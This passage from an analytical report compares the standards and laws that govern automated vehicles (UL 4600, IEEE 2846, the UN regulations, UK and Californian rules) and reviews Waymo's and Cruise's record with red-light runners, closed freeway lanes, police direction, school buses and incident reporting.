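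### UL 4600 and IEEE 2846

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and an independent assessment of that case. It does not prescribe particular tests or a crash rate. Developers must state the assumptions behind their claims and track indicators that would show a claim to be false. For example, if they assume that a car will encounter one red-light runner per 10,000 junction crossings, they can count these encounters across the fleet. A higher rate would mean that the argument needs revising, but tracking it would not protect a car during the next encounter.

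IEEE 2846, published in 2022, covers the assumptions in safety models such as RSS. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the kinds of road-user behaviour that a model must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. It leaves the values to the developer. An RSS developer must therefore assume some limit B on the braking of the car ahead, but may set it at 8 or 10 m/s². The standard also doesn't specify what the ego vehicle should do when the car ahead brakes harder than B.

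Both standards are voluntary, as are the three ISO documents, unless a law or contract refers to them.

### The UN rules

The rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 come in two versions. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

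Neither binds manufacturers by itself yet. Under a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation 185, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month.

Regulation 26 applies only where a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US road-safety regulator.)

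The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the January draft of the technical regulation. The draft requires manufacturers to build a safety case and describe the operational design domain, including roads, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which resembles the promise in RSS. When a collision is unavoidable, the system must also aim to reduce its severity, which RSS does not require.

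The UN draft sets no figure for how much a vehicle must reduce the severity of a collision. The earlier requirement curve limits the impact speed to 10.2 m/s, but under the UN wording a manufacturer could argue that slowing from 15 to 14 m/s also reduced the severity.

The UN uses the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state that a fallback is meant to reach, because the term does not imply that the remaining risk is minimal. Its members are still discussing how to assess that risk and what the vehicle must do after reaching that state.

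**Officers' instructions.** Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs interprets the rules as requiring strategies to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents", such as to pull over, give way or avoid a road. The manufacturer may rely on a remote operator or let the officer drive the vehicle. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, has objected to letting officers drive, saying in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that emergency crews don't bring extra people to move driverless cars.

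**Testing.** Under the same draft guidance, assessors may run tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it, so they can test failed assumptions but don't have to. Another proposal would require manufacturers to find the root cause of any collision during approval testing. If the driving system contributed, they would have to show that they had dealt with the cause.

Root-cause analysis could be hard for an end-to-end network. In an October 2026 paper, Japan lists it among the difficulties with such systems, along with reproducing their behaviour, and proposes considering whether they need their own requirements.

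The UK has found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessment, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary. Requirements that nobody assesses give little protection, so closing these gaps may matter more than adding requirements. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the agenda for the UN working group's meeting on 7–11 December 2026 includes end-to-end systems and SOTIF.

### The UK and California

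The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. These must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally in stated locations and circumstances. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. This definition leaves some room for the vehicle to cross a solid line in an emergency, but the Act doesn't rank the traffic rules. In 2025, the government set a target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

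California requires a permit to deploy driverless vehicles. To get one, a manufacturer must disclose the operational design domain, certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it, and describe how they react if they leave it anyway. It must also certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. These requirements address fog or a closed road better than they address the van, because the van appears inside the domain.

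A Californian law that applies from July 2026 requires a company to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of officials sending an emergency message about it. This is one of the few legal duties with a deadline that a tester could check. The two-minute limit suits a fire that will last for hours, but an ambulance already waiting behind a stopped vehicle needs a faster response.

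### US federal rules

NHTSA is developing the first federal requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. In July 2026, Morrison told Claims Journal that the agency would first seek comments to identify "behavioural competencies" (driving skills that a test can measure). Officials want to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. According to Tsipursky's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), the standards were still under development at the start of November.

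Two other federal efforts are easy to confuse with this one. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) covers a proposal about equipment, not driving. NHTSA is also updating its guidance, which may include chapters on emergency responders, roadworks and remote assistance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the guidance is voluntary and that the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

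China has moved faster than the United States towards binding national rules. In July 2026 it published a mandatory standard for automated driving that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

### What each instrument requires

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Must assumptions be declared? | Must behaviour outside them be specified? | Must it be tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
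| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Not about other road users' mistakes | Only for malfunctions | Only for malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Yes, as conditions that can trigger hazards | Developers must reduce the risk but choose how | Yes, against the developer's targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Yes, for the AI system's inputs | Only a process for responding to risks | Only where a safety requirement covers it |
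| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Yes, in the safety case | Yes, but the developer chooses the behaviour | Evidence required, but no set tests |
| IEEE 2846 | Voluntary | Yes, by type but without values | No | No |
| UN Regulations 185 and 26 | 185 not yet in force; 26 needs national adoption | Yes, through the operational design domain | In general terms, without numbers | Assessors may test it |
| UK Act | Passed, not yet fully in effect | Locations and circumstances only | Not in the Act | Not in the Act |
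| California's rules | In force | Yes, through the operational design domain | Yes, for leaving the domain and for emergency areas | By the manufacturer |
| US federal driving rules | Under development | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

A declared operational design domain need not include the assumptions about other road users that a driving system relies on. A manufacturer can list "urban junctions with traffic lights" without mentioning that its planner relies on cross traffic obeying those lights. Of the standards and laws in the table, only IEEE 2846 lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that developers must make.

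None of these standards and laws requires graceful degradation. Car B from the earlier graded test, whose braking suddenly collapses, could meet several of them if its overall record were good.

### Outcome standards or explicit rules

The UK and the UN both use a careful and competent human driver as their benchmark. This outcome standard sets how safe the vehicle must be and leaves the method to the developer. The alternative is to write rules for particular situations, such as an officer directing traffic against the lights.

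The main argument for outcome standards is that nobody can list every exception. Rules can also prescribe the wrong response. For example, a seemingly cautious rule to stop if an officer's gesture is unclear could leave the vehicle in the path of an ambulance. An outcome standard allows for new technology and lets developers weigh such dangers case by case.

Comparing the vehicle with a human driver leaves open which human it has to match. Under proposed UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers explain how they make the comparison. They may use a reference driver, compare behaviours, or combine approaches, and the guidance does not favour any one approach. The choice of driver can determine whether a crash counts as preventable, as the two cut-in models in UN Regulation 157 showed. The comparison also works poorly where the vehicle lacks something that every human driver has.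 For example, a firefighter can tell a driver to reverse ten metres, but a driverless car needs some other way to receive and obey that instruction.

Tsipursky argues for explicit rules. Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, but such figures don't count blocked ambulances or illegally passed school buses. The overall crash rate can also be low even if the vehicles crash more often than human drivers in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes over some distance, 10 of them where an officer is directing traffic. A fleet that has 320 crashes over the same distance, 30 of them where an officer is directing traffic, has 68% fewer crashes overall but three times as many in that situation.

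Tsipursky wants manufacturers to identify situations in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions or temporary road conditions, and to demonstrate what the vehicle does in each. Manufacturers should also show what happens when the vehicle's confidence drops, and regulators should know what remote operators may authorise. The confidence requirement is the weakest of these, because neural networks can be wrong while reporting high confidence. The vehicle should therefore also have to pass tests in which an assumption has failed but its confidence stays high.

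Regulators could make outcome standards more sensitive by counting near misses as well as crashes. The European Commission tested such indicators on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulators could use these measures to detect late braking for red-light runners before enough crashes had occurred to show it, but not to detect a car that blocks a fire station while safely stopped.

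Explicit rules also make compliance easier to judge, and Morrison wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Sidley notes that US federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, so a standard that only compares a vehicle with a careful human driver would be difficult to adopt there. Like any fixed test, explicit rules risk overfitting. If every test officer wears the same jacket and gives the same signal, a vehicle may learn to recognise little beyond that jacket and signal.

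Regulators would do better to keep an outcome standard for driving as a whole and add rules for exceptions that are foreseeable, serious and too rare for crash statistics to reveal in time. The rules should prescribe a result rather than a manoeuvre, and testers should vary the details of each test. One rule could set how quickly a stopped vehicle must clear an ambulance's path. The rule for the van could adopt the limits on impact speed described earlier.

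## What have driverless fleets done in rule-breaking and contradictory traffic?

Driverless taxis have driven far enough for crash statistics to provide some evidence of how they cope with a van that runs a red light. Those statistics are much less useful for judging how the taxis respond to a closed lane or an officer who overrules a green light, because a car can get either wrong without hitting anything. Evidence of those failures comes from recall filings, permit orders and news reports. Nearly all the evidence, including the crash statistics, concerns Waymo.

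### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The newest detailed comparison, Waymo (2026), covers more than 220 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through March 2026. It compares the cars with human drivers in the same five areas over the same period. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability* describes two earlier comparisons, one based on insurance claims.

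| Miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 220 million | Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | 94% |
| 220 million | Crashes in which an airbag deployed | 82% |
| 220 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to the police | 55% |

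In September, Waymo raised the first figure to 95%, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

The 94% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 instead of 50, or one per 74 million miles instead of one per 4.4 million. If such crashes occur independently, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 82% to 99%. Including the uncertainty in the human benchmark would widen the interval.

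The insurance study also compared Waymo with drivers of recent cars that have modern driver assistance. The reductions were only slightly smaller against this group, at 90% for bodily injury and 86% for property damage.

### Crashes that other people start

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so its comparison doesn't give the share in which another driver broke a rule. The types of crash provide indirect evidence. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found in a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. They estimated a 96% reduction in intersection crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

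Part of this reduction must come from Waymo's cars rarely running red lights. A rough calculation can separate that from how well they respond to other drivers who do. If every intersection crash involves two vehicles and exactly one of the drivers broke a rule, then of every 100 human drivers in such crashes, 50 broke a rule and 50 collided with someone who did. A fleet that never broke a rule but responded to violations no better than human drivers would still have 50 crashes. Waymo's rate corresponds to 4, so its cars avoided at least 46 of the 50 injury crashes that other drivers' violations would have caused, or 92%. At the lower end of the confidence interval, they avoided at least 37 of the 50, or 74%.

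This is fairly good evidence that the cars cope with red-light runners, if the benchmark is right and the cars encounter as many violations as other drivers do. "Avoided" includes collisions at speeds too low to injure anyone, which also count as successes under graceful degradation. The 55% reduction in police-reported crashes is weaker evidence that the cars cope with other drivers' violations, because a fleet could achieve most of it by not causing crashes.

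Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report of a crash in Houston in May 2026 that closely matches the van example. A Waymo car was entering a junction on green when a passenger car on the crossing road ran the red light. The Waymo car began to brake, then its test driver took over and continued braking, but the cars collided. The report lists property damage, no injuries and a speed of 6 mph (2.7 m/s) for the Waymo car. To compare that speed with the limit on impact speed derived earlier, testers would also need the approach speed and the distance at which the other car came into view.

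In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall SUV and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. But that estimate assumes the human was also driving at about 17 mph, so it doesn't show whether that speed was slow enough near a school.

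### Who did the counting, and on which roads

Waymo measures its own mileage, and its employees wrote much of the research that compares its cars with human drivers. They had to make choices that affect the result, such as how to correct for unreported minor crashes by human drivers. Outsiders can check the crashes more easily than the mileage, because NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figure of 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, mentioned earlier, makes it unlikely that Waymo's advantage comes only from its choice of method.

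The choice of roads is a more serious limitation. Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets, so the comparison is poor evidence about freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. A low crash rate on those roads doesn't show what a car will do when the road no longer matches the map, such as when workers close a lane.

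### Closed freeway lanes

By November 2026, Waymo had been trying to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones for seven months. The dates up to June come from Waymo's filing for an earlier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later ones come from *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Rivers and Wilkins, 2026).

| Date | Known entries into closed lanes or zones | Waymo's response |
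| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognise and respond to closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and resumed on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3, on Highway 101 near Burlingame | Paused freeway rides |

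In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs that marked a ramp as closed. They failed to use the signs to correct their plans, which still relied on the ramp being open.

In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones that separated the closed lane from the one beside it. According to the filing, the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is an error of perception, and the second is an error in ranking rules. Better cone detection would not fix the second error, because a car can recognise the closure and still enter it to avoid something else.

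The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also expanded remote assistance for cars that entered a zone. Slowing down when unsure is a form of graceful degradation, and it should make entering a zone less dangerous even if the car recognises it late.

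The entries in October and November show that the update didn't solve the problem, but not whether it made entries rarer. Waymo's next update, on 6 November, was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes on Highway 101 that workers had closed with cones.

Even if those three days had passed without incident, they would have been almost no evidence that the update worked. Eight entries in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. At that rate, three days would pass without an entry about half the time even if the update had no effect. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all would take two weeks without an entry, and longer if several cars tend to enter the same closure, as they did in April and May.

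Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven entries in October and November, so they do not count towards its crash rate, even though people may have been working in the closed lanes.

### The police traffic break

One day after the Highway 101 entries, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up behind a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California Highway Patrol officers use this manoeuvre to slow traffic, for example so that someone can clear debris ahead. A police car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. The Waymo car tried to pass anyway and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

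The driverless car seems to have relied on the assumption that it may overtake a slower vehicle when there is room. Police instructions take precedence over the ordinary rules, but here the officer gave the instruction only through the police car's movement, with no sign or hand signal to recognise. A system that treats a weaving car mainly as a hazard may try to get past it, which is the opposite of what the officer wants.

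The June update had also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open freeway would not necessarily meet that condition.

### California's restriction and the two recalls

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. The attempt to pass the police also contributed to the decision. The restriction covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for commercial deployment and one for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

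On 17 November, when the order became public, Waymo said it had also paused freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still plans to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

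Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. The second follows a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, the car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

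That system had recognised the officer and the signal, which is the difficult part for perception. It failed because it relied on the officer remaining visible while the instruction applied. The car needs to remember the last instruction, as it must when an officer lowers an arm after signalling. It should also treat the officer's disappearance as a reason for caution.

Waymo finished updating its software for manual traffic control on 6 November, before it filed the recall. According to Rivers, on 30 November the company still had no software remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways instead. This restriction narrows the operational design domain, which prevents further entries into closed freeway lanes but does not make the cars better at recognising a closure.

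The freeway restriction was therefore still in place going into December. To have it lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Paoletto reports that this includes showing that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

### School buses before and after the fix

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

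A long-standing feature in Waymo's cars was meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the feature sometimes made a car that had stopped for a bus drive on, which it had not done before, because the system classified the car as being in the bus's way.

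Each part may have looked reasonable on its own, since giving way to a bus is usually right and the new predictor may have been more accurate on average. But the old behaviour had depended on the predictor not reporting a stationary school bus as waiting for the car to move, an assumption that probably nobody wrote down. Terrosi and colleagues found a similar effect in simulation, where further training of the driving network made an unchanged safety monitor less useful.

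The first known case occurred on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a correction that stopped the car from putting the duty not to block other vehicles above the duty to stay stopped for the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, but no collisions.

A year later, after many more incidents, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked. The query covers nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal.

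These later violations don't prove that the original defect came back. A car can pass a school bus for other reasons, such as failing to detect the stop arm. NHTSA opened its first investigation after a news report about a car that approached a stopped bus from a side street and drove past the front of it. From a side street, a bus looks different than it does from behind. The fleet has also grown, so total violations could rise even if the rate fell.

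The query does show that removing one cause of a failure does not by itself restore the guarantee. Waymo's correction could support the claim that cars no longer drive on because they think they are blocking a bus. But a child crossing the road needs the car to stay stopped while the lights are flashing, whatever might cause an error. To support that guarantee, engineers would have to test with school buses seen from many angles and with partly hidden stop arms, then repeat the tests whenever they change the predictor.

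### One power cut, many stopped cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

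The cars had coped reasonably well with the missing signal, the obvious violation of their assumptions. But the assumption that requests for help would arrive a few at a time proved false.

Waymo planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer human confirmations. That should reduce the backlog of requests, but it also removes a human check at junctions where other drivers may not stop. To test the change, Waymo would have to simulate an outage across a whole fleet, because one car would not create a backlog.

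### A fallback that caused further injury

The most serious known failure of a fallback involved Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise said in its recall filing, which covered 950 vehicles, that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car and responded, as designed for such collisions, by pulling out of traffic. This fallback relied on the software classifying the collision correctly, and it moved the car without establishing where the pedestrian was.

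It is unclear whether better driving could have prevented the first impact, given how suddenly the pedestrian landed in front of the car. The dragging was avoidable because the car had already stopped. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company later changed its software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

### What incident reports leave out

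Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Regulators depend on companies for most of what they know about a crash, including what the software detected and why it acted as it did.

The reporting order covers crashes, so companies need not report a car that illegally passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo found its first known school-bus violation by monitoring its own fleet, and the car received no citation. Other cases became known because a police officer issued a ticket or a bystander filmed the car. A company that monitors its fleet closely may therefore appear to have more failures than one that doesn't.

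Even reported crashes can be hard to classify. In Houston, Waymo's software was driving when the other car ran a red light, but the report lists the system as not engaged because the test driver had taken over. Counting only crashes with the system engaged would omit this case, even though the software faced the violation under study.

In another report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, from Austin in May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic. It moved off after the cross traffic had cleared and was in a collision with a passenger car. The Waymo may have misread an officer's signal, or the other driver may have ignored one. These are different kinds of failure, but either would be counted as one crash with property damage.

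Incident counts from public AI databases are also difficult to convert into meaningful rates per mile. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the United States. The paper acknowledges that the two rates are hard to compare. Its incidents include near misses and software anomalies from several places, but its mileage covers only California.

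The largest gap in the public data is the number of violations that the cars handled well. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals is a rare published example, but Waymo released it without a count of the crossings that went wrong. The public knows of eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. That is a failure rate of about 1 in 1,250 if the fleet passed 10,000 closures in that time, but 1 in 125,000 if it passed a million. Waymo could estimate the total from its own recordings, and publishing it would let regulators judge whether the next update reduces the failure rate or the cars have merely met fewer closures.
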